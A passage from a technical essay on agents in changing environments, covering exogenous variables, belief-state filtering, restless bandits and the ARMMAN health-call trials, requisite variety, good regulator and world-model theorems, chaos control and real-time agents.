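Another family of methods trains a neural network to predict which action the agent took, given observations from before and after the step. Clouds that drift past regardless of the action don't help with this prediction, so the network doesn't need to represent them. Trimponias and Dietterich describe how Pathak and colleagues used such an *inverse dynamics* model in 2017 to stop uncontrollable parts of the environment from affecting how an agent explores.

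The network can discard information the agent needs. Suppose a self-driving car gathers data by choosing its actions at random. The traffic lights then contain no information about whether the car braked, so the network can ignore them, even though a good driver has to obey them. If a competent driver gathers the data instead, the colour of the light is an excellent clue to whether the car braked. Representing the light then helps the network predict braking, although the driver doesn't control the light.

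A network trained to predict the agent's action can leave out variables that the agent can control. When the mail robot picks up a letter, the mailbox becomes empty and the robot is now carrying mail. Either change is enough to identify the action, so the network may represent only what the robot is carrying, leaving the robot with no record of whether mail was waiting. Trimponias and Dietterich note that predicting the action is generally not enough for good control and usually comes without guarantees.

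Later methods predict an action from observations several steps apart, which helps with delayed effects. Trimponias and Dietterich write that one such method, by Lamb and colleagues (2023), is guaranteed to find the smallest state containing everything needed to control the agent. The guarantee applies to a setting where the exogenous part is treated as noise, so the method suits the example of the birds over the forest trail better than that of the traffic lights.

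### Weather and market prices

Weather shows most clearly why "uncontrollable" does not mean "irrelevant". Maran and colleagues give the example of a reservoir whose operator decides how much water to release. The water level follows the rule

next level = level + net inflow − release

The net inflow includes rain and evaporation. The operator can't change the rain, but needs to release much more water before a storm than in a drought. A policy that ignored the inflow would either flood the valley or run out of water.

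Whether a reservoir's net inflow is exogenous depends partly on the reservoir's shape. If the sides slope, the water's surface area grows as the level rises, and evaporation increases with it. The operator's releases change the level, so they also affect the net inflow, which makes it endogenous. Maran and colleagues treat net inflow as exogenous for reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. A modeller could also model rain and evaporation separately, which would keep the rain exogenous for a reservoir of any shape.

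A share price is harder to classify because it can be effectively exogenous or endogenous, depending on how much the agent trades. If someone sells ten shares of a large company, the effect on the price is too small to matter, so the price is effectively exogenous for that person. If a pension fund sells a tenth of the company, its selling lowers the price, which makes the price endogenous for the fund.

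A modeller can keep the price exogenous even for the fund. Maran and colleagues cite work by Almgren and Chriss (2001) showing that, under mild assumptions, a modeller can account for a trader's effect on the price by changing the reward. The exogenous variable is then the price as it would have been without the trader, and the reward includes a penalty for moving the market. In Maran and colleagues' simulation, part of this penalty grows with the square of the number of shares sold in one interval, so that part is ten times as large for selling 100 shares at once as for selling ten shares in each of ten intervals.

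The model still includes the fund's influence, but in the reward instead of the price. This works as long as someone can estimate what the price would have been without the fund's sales. That estimate becomes much harder to make if other traders notice the sales and change their plans in response.

### Is the line just a modelling choice?

These examples suggest an objection that if a modeller can make an endogenous price exogenous by rewriting the model, the distinction may be a fact about the model and not about the world. A modeller can mathematically rewrite any discrete MDP so that all its randomness is exogenous, which strengthens the objection.

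To rewrite the model, the modeller draws a random number u between 0 and 1 at each step, independently of the state and the action. A fixed rule then determines the next state from the present state, the action and u. For the robot with unreliable wheels, the rule is that an attempted move succeeds if u is below 0.9 and fails otherwise. The slip was an uncertain effect of the robot's action in the original model, but in the new one all the uncertainty comes from u, which the robot can't influence. Both models give the same outcome probabilities for every action.

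The objection is right that the modeller partly chooses the sources of randomness in a model, as well as the variables, the time horizon and the size of effect that counts as negligible. But rewriting the model to attribute all the chance to u doesn't change which variables the agent can influence. In the building where the robot's wheels jolt a loose chute, making the robot move still raises the probability of a letter in the box from 0 to 0.2, so the mailbox is endogenous in both versions. The rewriting only adds an exogenous variable that nobody can observe.

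There is also more than one way to do the rewriting, and different versions can imply different causes and effects. Suppose that a letter arrives with probability 0.2 whether the robot moves or stays still. Under one rule, a letter arrives whenever u is below 0.2. Under another, it arrives when u is below 0.2 if the robot stays still, and when u is above 0.8 if the robot moves. The two rules produce identical transition functions. But if u is 0.1, the letter arrives under the first rule whether or not the robot moves, while under the second it arrives only if the robot stays still. The first rule fits the ordinary building, and the second fits a building where the robot's movement blocks some letters and releases others. Choosing between them requires knowing how the mail gets into the box.

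Misjudging what an agent can influence can lead to bad estimates. Maran and colleagues' trader reuses past observations, which is valid only if prices would have been the same after a different trade. This is nearly true for someone selling ten shares. But a pension fund that uses last year's prices to estimate what it would have earned by selling a million more shares will overestimate its profit, because those sales would have lowered the prices.

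## Tracking a hidden state that keeps changing

Unlike a trader, who can see the current share price, the mail robot can't see the mailbox from the office, and mail may have arrived since its last visit. The robot therefore has to keep revising its belief state (its probability for each possible state) as the world changes, a process engineers call *filtering*.

### Predicting and correcting

The standard update, which Kaelbling and colleagues derive from basic probability theory, has two steps. The first is prediction, in which the agent applies the transition function to its old belief b:

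b̂(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum runs over every state s that the world may have been in. The agent has to do this even after a no-op.

The second step is correction, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule to its new observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̂(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

A state becomes more probable if it made the observation likely. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

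Suppose the robot has just emptied the mailbox, so its probability that mail is waiting is 0. It moves to a neighbouring room, waits there for one step and comes back. Prediction gives these probabilities of waiting mail:

- after one step, 0.2
- after two steps, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36
- after three steps, 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.488

Only sensor readings taken in the mailroom change this belief. There, the sensor misses waiting mail 8% of the time and is right about an empty box 95% of the time. If it reports no mail, the probability of mail falls to

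0.488 × 0.08 / (0.488 × 0.08 + 0.512 × 0.95) ≈ 0.074

If it reports mail, the probability rises to about 0.946. If it reports no mail and the robot then does nothing for one more step, the probability rises from 0.074 to 0.074 + 0.926 × 0.2, or about 0.26.

Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the present state, so the robot can forget its past readings. Remembering only the most likely state would not be enough. An empty box is the most likely state both one step and three steps after a pickup, but the probability that the box is not empty rises from 0.2 to 0.488, which gives the robot a much better reason to go and check.

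### How fast information decays

An agent that does nothing in a static environment keeps whatever knowledge it had, but the mailroom robot's knowledge goes out of date even when no one acts or makes a mistake.

Niño-Mora and Pellitero García (2026), in *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence*, give a formula for this decay. They model patients who may stop following a treatment. At each step without contact from a health worker, a patient who is following the treatment lapses with probability p, and one who has lapsed resumes it with probability q. If the probability that a patient has lapsed is x now, then after t steps without contact it is

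hₜ(x) = z + (x − z)(1 − p − q)ᵗ, where z = p / (p + q)

The second term is what remains of the earlier information, and it shrinks by the same factor at every step. For the mailbox, p is 0.2 and q is 0, because mail never leaves by itself, so the factor is 0.8. Depending on the sensor reading, the robot's probability was 0.946 or 0.074, a difference of 0.87. One step later, the difference is 0.70.

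However, the robot's uncertainty peaks about three steps after a pickup and then falls. After 20 steps, the robot can be almost 99% sure that mail is waiting. If colleagues also emptied a full box with probability 0.1 at each step, the factor would be 0.7 and z would be 2/3. Less than 3% of an observation's influence would then remain after ten steps, and the robot would put the probability of mail at about two in three whatever it had seen.

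### When to look

Since information decays, the robot has to decide how often to renew it. Suppose that a visit costs 1 and always clears the mail, and that every step that ends with mail waiting also costs 1. If the robot visits after every n steps, and mail arrives with probability p at each step, the average cost per step is

C(n) = [1 + Σₖ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)] / n, with k running from 1 to n

For visits every four steps and p = 0.2, this is (1 + 0.2 + 0.36 + 0.488 + 0.590) / 4, or about 0.66. Other intervals cost more:

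| Steps between visits | Cost per step if p = 0.2 | Cost per step if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.050 |
| 3 | 0.683 | 0.430 |
| 4 | **0.660** | 0.369 |
| 5 | 0.662 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 0.675 | 0.328 |
| 7 | 0.691 | **0.324** |
| 8 | 0.709 | 0.326 |

Checking after every step costs more than never checking, which costs at most 1 per step. When mail arrives a quarter as often, the best interval is a little less than twice as long. For small p, the probability of mail after k steps is roughly kp, so the cost is lowest when n is near √(2/p), which is 3.2 for the first column and 6.3 for the second.

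A visit in this example both reveals whether there is mail and removes it. Boutilier and colleagues also give their robot a separate action that checks for mail without removing it. Boutilier and Poole's *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* gives a similar example, in which a robot can check whether its user wants coffee, at a penalty of 0.5, before fetching some, at a penalty of 1.

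Looking without acting can be worthwhile if it prevents wasted trips. Suppose the mail robot could check a perfectly accurate mailroom camera after every step, at a cost of 0.1 per look, and visit only when it saw mail. Its average cost per step would be 0.5 (0.1 for the camera, 0.2 for waiting mail and 0.2 for visits), compared with 0.66 for the best fixed schedule.

### Many processes and few visits

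The problem is harder when the robot has many mailboxes to look after and can visit only a few at each step. This is an example of a *restless bandit* problem, which the mathematician Peter Whittle introduced in 1988. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler chooses which of several arms to pull, and an arm stays as it was unless the gambler pulls it, whereas restless arms can change either way.

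In the transition matrices below for Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's patients, each pair gives the probabilities that the patient will be following the treatment, or will have lapsed, at the next step.

| Patient now | Contacted (active) | Left alone (passive) | Left alone in an ordinary bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the treatment | (1 − p, p) | (1 − p, p) | (1, 0) |
| Lapsed | (1 − p, p) | (q, 1 − q) | (0, 1) |

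Contacting a lapsed patient brings them back to the treatment at once, but they may lapse again during the same step. Similarly, visiting a mailbox clears it, but new mail may then arrive.

The ordinary problem is much easier, as Niño-Mora (2023) explains in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*. Gittins and Jones showed that a gambler can maximise total discounted reward by calculating a number, called an *index*, for each arm separately and always pulling the arm with the highest index. Nobody knows an equally efficient way to solve the restless version exactly. *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1999) shows that the restless version is complete for polynomial space, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm exists for such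 problems. Niño-Mora notes that the problem is this hard even if every arm changes in a perfectly predictable way, so the difficulty comes from deciding how to share limited attention rather than from chance.

Whittle proposed an approximate solution. Suppose the planner may contact M patients per step *on average*, instead of exactly M at every step, and pays a price for each contact. The problem then splits into a separate, much easier problem for each patient. A patient's *Whittle index* is the price at which contacting them now and leaving them alone are equally good. (Whittle described it as an equivalent subsidy for leaving an arm alone.) At each step, the planner contacts the M patients with the highest indices. This method requires each arm to be *indexable*, meaning that raising the price never makes contact worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before.

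The mailbox has such an index. After three steps without a visit, it is the visit price c at which intervals of three and four steps cost the same:

(c + 1.048) / 3 = (c + 1.638) / 4, so c ≈ 0.72

The index is 0.16 after one step, 0.42 after two, 0.72 after three and 1.05 after four. It first exceeds the actual price of 1 after four steps, which is the best interval in the table above.

The Whittle index can rank patients very differently from the probability that they have lapsed. Suppose two patients have not been contacted for a long time. Both resume treatment unaided with probability 0.01 per step, but the first lapses with probability 0.05 per step and the second with probability 0.35. By the formula for z, the first has lapsed with probability 0.83 and the second with probability 0.97. A single call still helps the first patient more, adding about 13.9 steps of treatment compared with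 2.7 for the second, because the second will probably lapse again soon. These gains equal the patients' Whittle indices.

In Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's simulations, this mistake led to worse results. In 720 cases with two types of patient who rarely recovered unaided, they compared several rules with an upper bound on what any rule could achieve. Choosing the patients with the greatest immediate expected gain fell short of the bound by 10.1% on average. Choosing patients in turn fell short by 3.6%, and the Whittle index by 0.4%.

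Theory also gives us reason to expect Whittle's relaxation to work well for large populations. In *On an index policy for restless bandits* (1990), Weber and Weiss proved that as the numbers of arms and contacts grow in proportion, the best achievable reward per arm approaches the reward in the relaxed problem.

### Field trials in India

The best-known field trials of restless bandits took place at ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening, and health workers have time to call only some of them. The researchers treated each woman as an arm and counted her as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. ARMMAN logged this, so the researchers could see her state but did not know her transition probabilities.

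In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues estimated these probabilities by grouping 4,238 past participants into 40 clusters. They could then calculate every index in advance, two for each cluster. An exact solution for 7,668 women would have had to consider 2⁷⁶⁶⁸ combinations of their states.

The trial ran for seven weeks in 2021 and randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. One group received no calls initiated by ARMMAN. In each of the other two, health workers called about 225 women a week, choosing them by Whittle index in one group and by enrolment date in the other. Mate and colleagues measured how far engagement fell below its starting level each week and added up the weekly drops. The total was 1,944 in the group without calls. Calls by enrolment date reduced it by 5.2%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.740),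 and calls by Whittle index reduced it by 32.0% (p = 0.044). The total was 28.3% lower in the index group than in the enrolment-date group, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.098).

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARMMAN began using the system routinely in April 2022 and that it served more than 350,000 mothers. A second trial, with 9,000 women, compared two ways of training the model that estimates the transition probabilities. Relative to no calls, a model trained to predict the probabilities accurately reduced engagement drops by 10%, while one trained to choose calls that would lead to more listening reduced them by 31%. The more accurate model was less useful because errors in the probabilities matter only if they change who gets a call.

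Listening is only a means to better health, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats the effect of such programmes on lasting health as a separate question. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested for effects beyond listening in a trial with 34,453 women. Listening fell by 8.5% in the comparison group and rose by 3.6% among women who received a call. In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who received a call were still taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of the others (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). There was no significant difference on most of the 23 survey questions, or in the third cohort, where women already listened more.

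This is weak evidence that the calls changed behaviour. With 23 questions, chance alone would produce about one result with p below 0.05, and the survey found two. The other was on the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008), which Dasgupta and colleagues interpret as a gain in knowledge. But the answers scored as correct were weights of 2.5 kilograms or more, and 99% of women in both groups said they knew the weight, so the difference may be in the babies' weights. The groups were also not fully comparable. The survey left out women who did not answer their call, about 23% of those selected, while the comparison group included women who might not have answered either.

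### When the model of unseen change is wrong

Kaelbling and colleagues' method assumes "a complete and correct model" of how the world changes. The agent updates its belief about the present state but not the transition function.

Suppose the mail robot assumes an arrival probability of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.2. It visits every seven steps, expecting to find mail on 30% of its visits, and finds it on 79%. A person reading the robot's records would soon notice the discrepancy, but the robot resets its belief to 0 after each pickup and keeps predicting with 0.05. To learn the true rate by filtering, it would need a model that includes the rate in the hidden state, as hidden-mode models do for a fixed list of possibilities.

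The mistake is worse if the model rules out a change. If the robot assumes that mail never arrives by itself, prediction leaves the probability of mail at 0 after a pickup. When the sensor then reports mail, the correction multiplies 0 by 0.92, which is still 0, so the robot treats the report as a false alarm. It would do the same after ten reports in a row, although by its own model ten consecutive false alarms have a probability of about one in ten trillion. If the model instead included a 0.001 probability of mail arriving at each step, three reports in a row would raise the robot's belief that there is mail to about 0.87.

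A designer can detect such errors by monitoring the denominator in the correction step, which is the probability the model assigned to what the agent then observed. A long run of very low values suggests that the model is wrong. But this works only if the agent keeps looking, and the agent uses the same model to decide when to look. If a robot's model rules out mail arriving, the robot has no reason to visit the mailroom, so it never receives the observations that would count against the model.

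The same problem can arise when choosing whom to call. In the first week of Mate and colleagues' trial, the women selected by the index came from only four clusters, while those selected by enrolment date came from 20. The researchers had no data on the effect of a call for a few clusters, so they estimated the missing values with a rule of thumb. If such an estimate is too low, women in that cluster get few or no calls, and the program collects little evidence that calls would have helped them. Calling a few women at random each week would provide that evidence, but it would leave fewer calls for women with a higher index.

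## How far an agent can control what it can predict

An agent can know exactly what will happen and still be unable to change it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse years ahead, but nobody can delay one. An agent can also control an outcome without predicting the disturbances that affect it. A sailor who doesn't know when the next gust will come can still hold the boat on course.

A variable is *predictable* if an agent can tell in advance what value it will take when the agent does nothing. It is *controllable* if the agent can bring it to a value the agent chooses.

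| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Water level in a bath with the tap running | Time of the next eclipse |
| Unpredictable | Heading of a boat in gusty wind | Winning lottery numbers |

Both properties come in degrees. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call a system *perfectly controllable* in state x if, for every target state x′, there is an action c with Pr(x′ | x, c) = 1. An agent can influence a system without meeting this condition. The mail robot can empty the mailbox, which makes the mailbox endogenous, but it can't fill it, so it can't bring the mailbox to every state.

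### The law of requisite variety

How much an agent can control depends partly on how many different things it can do. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated this as a law.

Suppose something outside the agent's control sets a dial to one of eight equally likely positions, numbered 0 to 7. The agent observes the position and can turn the dial forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. Its goal is for the dial to end in the same position every time. The best it can do is turn the dial to 3 when it starts anywhere from 0 to 3, and to 7 when it starts anywhere from 4 to 7.

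*Ashby Ch 11*, a guide to the chapter on the law, explains why with a table that has a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell. For the dial, the argument runs as follows:

1. No outcome appears twice in the same column, because turning two different positions by the same amount never brings them together.
2. To get the same outcome from several disturbances, the agent therefore needs a different response to each.
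3. With four responses, it can do this for at most four disturbances.
4. Eight disturbances therefore leave at least 8/4 = 2 outcomes.

In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby's term *variety* can mean the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the dial, this is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. The agent already sees every disturbance perfectly, so it needs more responses rather than better information.

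The main objection to the law is that it depends on the condition in step 1, which many real systems don't meet. If a spring pulled the dial back to 0 from every position, there would be only one outcome even if the agent did nothing. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online article, calls this buffering and subtracts a further term, K = log₂ k, from the right-hand side, where k is the most times an outcome can appear in a column. For the spring, k is 8, so K is 3 bits and the bound falls to zero.

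The same article gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity. The mail robot also benefits from a many-to-one effect, since a pickup leaves the box empty whether or not there was a letter in it.

The law is also about the number of different outcomes, regardless of how desirable they are. A user who only wants the dial to show an odd number will be satisfied with either 3 or 7, but these still count as two outcomes.

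### What feedback adds

The agent with the dial knows the disturbance exactly. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), ask how much a controller can achieve with limited information. They measure uncertainty about a state X by its *entropy*, in bits:

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Eight equally likely positions have an entropy of 3 bits, and a known position has an entropy of 0. An *open-loop* controller chooses its action without looking at the state, and a *closed-loop* controller looks first, which engineers call feedback. If ΔH is the amount by which one action reduces the entropy of the state, then

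ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy the controller can achieve without observing the state. I(X; C) is the *mutual information* between the state X and the controller's choice of action C, which is the number of bits of information C provides about X.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the state is 0 or 1 and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. If both values are equally likely, neither action reduces the uncertainty unless the controller observes the state. A controller that does can use that one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, by flipping every 1 and leaving every 0 so that the result is always 0.

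The dial works the same way. Turning it without looking never reduces the entropy, and a choice among four turns can carry at most 2 bits. The entropy can therefore fall from 3 bits to no less than 1, which is Ashby's limit.

The argument for the bound relies on Touchette and Lloyd's observation that a closed-loop controller, once it has looked, is an open-loop controller with a narrower range of states to deal with:

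1. Looking reduces the average uncertainty about the state from H(X) to H(X) − I(X; C).
2. The action can then remove at most ΔH_open more.
3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does. The total reduction therefore can't exceed the sum of the two parts.

Step 2 works only if ΔH_open is the greatest reduction over all possible starting distributions, not just the reduction for the actual one. Suppose a trolley is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. Action A moves it from room 2 to room 1 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Action B moves it from rooms 3 and 4 to room 1, from room 1 to room 3, and from room 2 to room 4. A controller that can't observe the trolley reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5 with either action. A controller that knows only whether the trolley is in the first two rooms or the last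 two has one bit of information and can always bring it to room 1. This removes 2 bits, which is more than the 0.5 bits removed without observation plus the 1 bit of information. The bound still holds because action A removes 1 bit when the trolley has a 50% chance of being in each of rooms 1 and 2, so ΔH_open is 1 bit and the bound is 2 bits.

A dial that always ends on the wrong number has an entropy of 0, so low entropy doesn't guarantee success. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control takes more than limiting entropy, but they call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. Their bound is also only an upper limit, which an agent may be unable to reach. Astronomers, for example, have plenty of information about the Moon but no action that uses it. The bound also covers only one action at a time, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) treats repeated actions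 separately.

### Whether a good regulator needs a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that successful regulation requires a model of how the system works as well as knowledge of its present state. A *regulator* is a controller designed to keep outcomes steady. In their set-up, the system's state s and the regulator's response r together determine the outcome, and an optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcome.

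Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, so that r = h(s) for some function h. In the theorem, being a model means only this. If a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, because the outcomes would then be less evenly spread. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If it uses several responses to produce that outcome, it can drop all but one.

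The proof establishes much less than the paper's title states. Conant and Ashby note that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth also objects that a function of the state can be too simple to deserve the name of a model. For example, a mail robot that stays in the mailroom and does a pickup at every step always leaves the box empty. Its response is the same in every state, but a constant response is still a function of the state, so the robot counts as a model of the mailbox under the theorem.

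Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the resulting error. A regulator that responds only to errors always lets some variation through. For example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold.

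Such a regulator can still eliminate the error in the long run if the disturbance follows a regular pattern. The *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, describes what the regulator needs for this. Suppose a steady draught would cool a room by 6 degrees. One rule sets the heating to half the last shortfall. The room then settles at 4 degrees too cold, because the heater supplies 2 degrees only while the shortfall is 4. Another rule adds half the last shortfall to the present heating. The shortfall then falls from 6 to 3 to 1.5 and continues towards zero.

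Once the shortfall is zero, the error signal no longer contains any information about the draught, but the heater must keep supplying 6 degrees. It can do this because the controller stores a number that stays constant by itself, as the draught does. If the draught rose and fell each day, the controller would need a part that generates a daily cycle. Under this principle, a controller contains a model if its own workings reproduce the pattern of the disturbance. The classic result is for linear systems, and it applies to controllers that must still eliminate the error if the room or the heater differs slightly from the design. It does not cover gusts that follow no pattern.

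*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that both results define "internal model" so loosely that they cover systems that don't use one, and that neither result is evidence that agents need one. The objection is stronger against Conant and Ashby's theorem, because the robot that always does a pickup responds the same way whatever happens, while the heater's stored number does depend on how strong the draught is.

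### Two repairs

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a reason to remember what it observes. The regulator receives some data, keeps a summary of it, and later receives more data that determines which decision problem it faces. Suppose the mail robot leaves the mailroom and its user later offers it a bet that pays 1 if mail is waiting, at a price the robot doesn't know in advance. At a price of 0.3, the robot should refuse if its probability of mail is 0.2 and accept if it is 0.488. For any two different probabilities, some price lies between them and makes the right decision different, so the robot's summary has to distinguish all of them.

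Wentworth proves that the summary is equivalent to a belief state, the Bayesian probability distribution over the system's state, under three conditions. The regulator must decide optimally, it must store as little information as possible, and the later problems must be varied enough that any two different distributions require different choices in at least one of them. A real agent may decide suboptimally or store more than it needs, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

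Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take the opposite approach and prove something weaker about every good regulator. They consider a deterministic agent and environment, along with a set G of acceptable combinations of an agent state x and an environment state y. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states

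ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

After the agent acts and receives its next sensor reading, the combined system is still in R, so the states the agent now "believes" possible still include the environment's actual state.

The belief can be trivial, however. A doorstop has only one state, so it always "believes" that the door is somewhere in R, whereas a detective's beliefs change as evidence rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers both, and they say that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent. The theorem therefore can't show whether an agent has learned anything about its environment.

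### What general agents have to encode

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its world. Such an agent can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, by reacting to what it senses and treating the world as its own best model.

Their environment is an MDP without a reward function. It has finitely many states, the agent can see all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. The transition function never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ if its probability of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, which is a form of regret bound. If P is the true probability of a transition, then someone who knows only how the agent acts for each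 goal can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two predictions. Suppose the mail robot can always see the mailbox and will wait beside it 100 times while it is empty. If the robot turns left first, it succeeds when a letter arrives during at most k of those waits. If it turns right first, it succeeds when a letter arrives during more than k of them. If the probability of a letter arriving during each wait is 0.2, an optimal robot turns right when k is 19 and left when k is 20. We can therefore estimate the probability from the value of k at which the robot switches.

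For P = 0.2, an agent that never fails on goals of up to 101 subgoals must encode the probability to within 0.057, or to within 0.08 if its failure rate is 50%. The robot cannot influence how often letters arrive, but it must still encode that probability because the transition function includes exogenous events.

The bound allows large relative errors for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the permitted error is about 0.0045 even for an agent that never fails, so such an agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need to encode the transition probabilities at all.

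One might object that these goals are little more than questions about probabilities, so an agent that achieves them will unsurprisingly have the answers, and that a useful agent might never face such goals. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only n simple goals, not every possible one. They also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition function with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals. They add that the theorem does not show whether an agent uses the encoded model to plan.

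The restriction to fully observed environments matters more when an agent's surroundings change without the agent seeing it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and sometimes act at random, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals still refer to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The result fails if the goals refer only to observations. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

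*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with low average regret on bets about future observations needs a memory that distinguishes histories calling for opposite, confident bets. For example, suppose the robot is next door to the mailroom and sees exactly the same thing one step after a pickup as nine steps after. If it goes straight back, it will find mail with probability 0.36 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. A robot with no memory has to bet the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong more often than necessary in one of them.

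An observer can also use bets at many odds to recover the probabilities the agent assigns to future observations. The observer generally can't recover the hidden transition function, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. If colleagues sometimes take a letter out of the box and put it back between the robot's visits, the robot can predict everything it will see without knowing this. No one has shown that a capable agent must model hidden changes that don't affect its observations, even if those changes matter to the user. All three papers also assume a fixed transition function, so they don't show what an agent must encode when that function changes over time.

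### Control without long forecasts

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Touchette and Lloyd use the *logistic map*, a simple rule for a number x between 0 and 1. One version is

next x = 4x(1 − x)

There is no randomness in this rule, but a small error in x doubles on average at each step. If errors grow by λ bits per step, a forecast stays within a given tolerance for roughly

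log₂(tolerance / initial error) / λ

steps, which is the *prediction horizon*. Here λ is 1. With an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is about 17 steps. Measuring x a thousand times more accurately adds only 10 more.

Keeping x steady is much easier. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a method that Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published in 1990, which makes small changes to the multiplier (here 4) whenever x comes close to a target. A suitable target is 0.75, because the rule turns 0.75 into 0.75. If x is off target by a small amount e and the controller adds d to the multiplier, the next deviation is approximately

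−2e + 0.1875d

Setting d to 10.67e makes this zero. (Touchette and Lloyd print the correction with a minus sign, which would make the deviation grow at this target.) If x starts at 0.76, it is 0.01 off target. Without corrections, the deviation is about 0.02 after one step and 0.04 after two. With corrections, it is about 0.0009 after one step and less than 0.00001 after two. The controller can keep x near the target indefinitely, although nobody could forecast the uncontrolled system 50 steps ahead from a measurement that accurate. To do this, it needs a good model of a single step near the target and must keep measuring x.

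With this method, the controller has to wait until x comes close to 0.75, and it can't use small changes to hold x at a value that the rule would immediately move far away. It also needs something in the system that it can adjust. Weather forecasters face the same growth of errors but have no comparable way to steer a storm. Engineers have more influence over fluid flowing along a wall, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies an information-based theory of control to reducing drag in turbulent flow by acting at the wall.

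Under Touchette and Lloyd's bound, if every available action lets uncertainty grow by at least λ bits per step, such a controller needs at least λ bits of feedback per step to cancel the growth. To keep x within an interval of width 0.02 when λ is 1, the controller must locate it to within 0.01 at every step. If it measured x only once every ten steps, the uncertainty would double ten times between measurements, so it would have to locate x to within about 0.00002.

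## When the world changes between observing and acting

The controller that holds x near 0.75 measures x and corrects it within the same step. Most agents take longer to choose an action, and the environment can change in the meantime. Suppose the mail robot sees an empty mailbox and takes three steps to decide whether to leave. By the time it moves, mail is waiting with probability 0.488, but its decision is based on the empty mailbox it saw.

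### Environments that wait and environments that don't

Side by side, the usual turn-based loop and the real-time loop of Schneider and colleagues work as follows:

| Turn-based loop | Real-time loop |
|---|---|
| The agent observes the state. | The agent observes the state. |
| The agent reasons for as long as it likes. | The agent starts reasoning, and the environment waits for a fixed interval. |
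| The environment applies the agent's action. | The environment applies the agent's action if it is ready, and a null action if not. |
| The state changes once per action. | The state changes once per interval. |

Taking no action can be fatal. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents real-time versions of three games. In its version of Snake, a snake that receives no instruction keeps moving in the same direction, even towards a wall.

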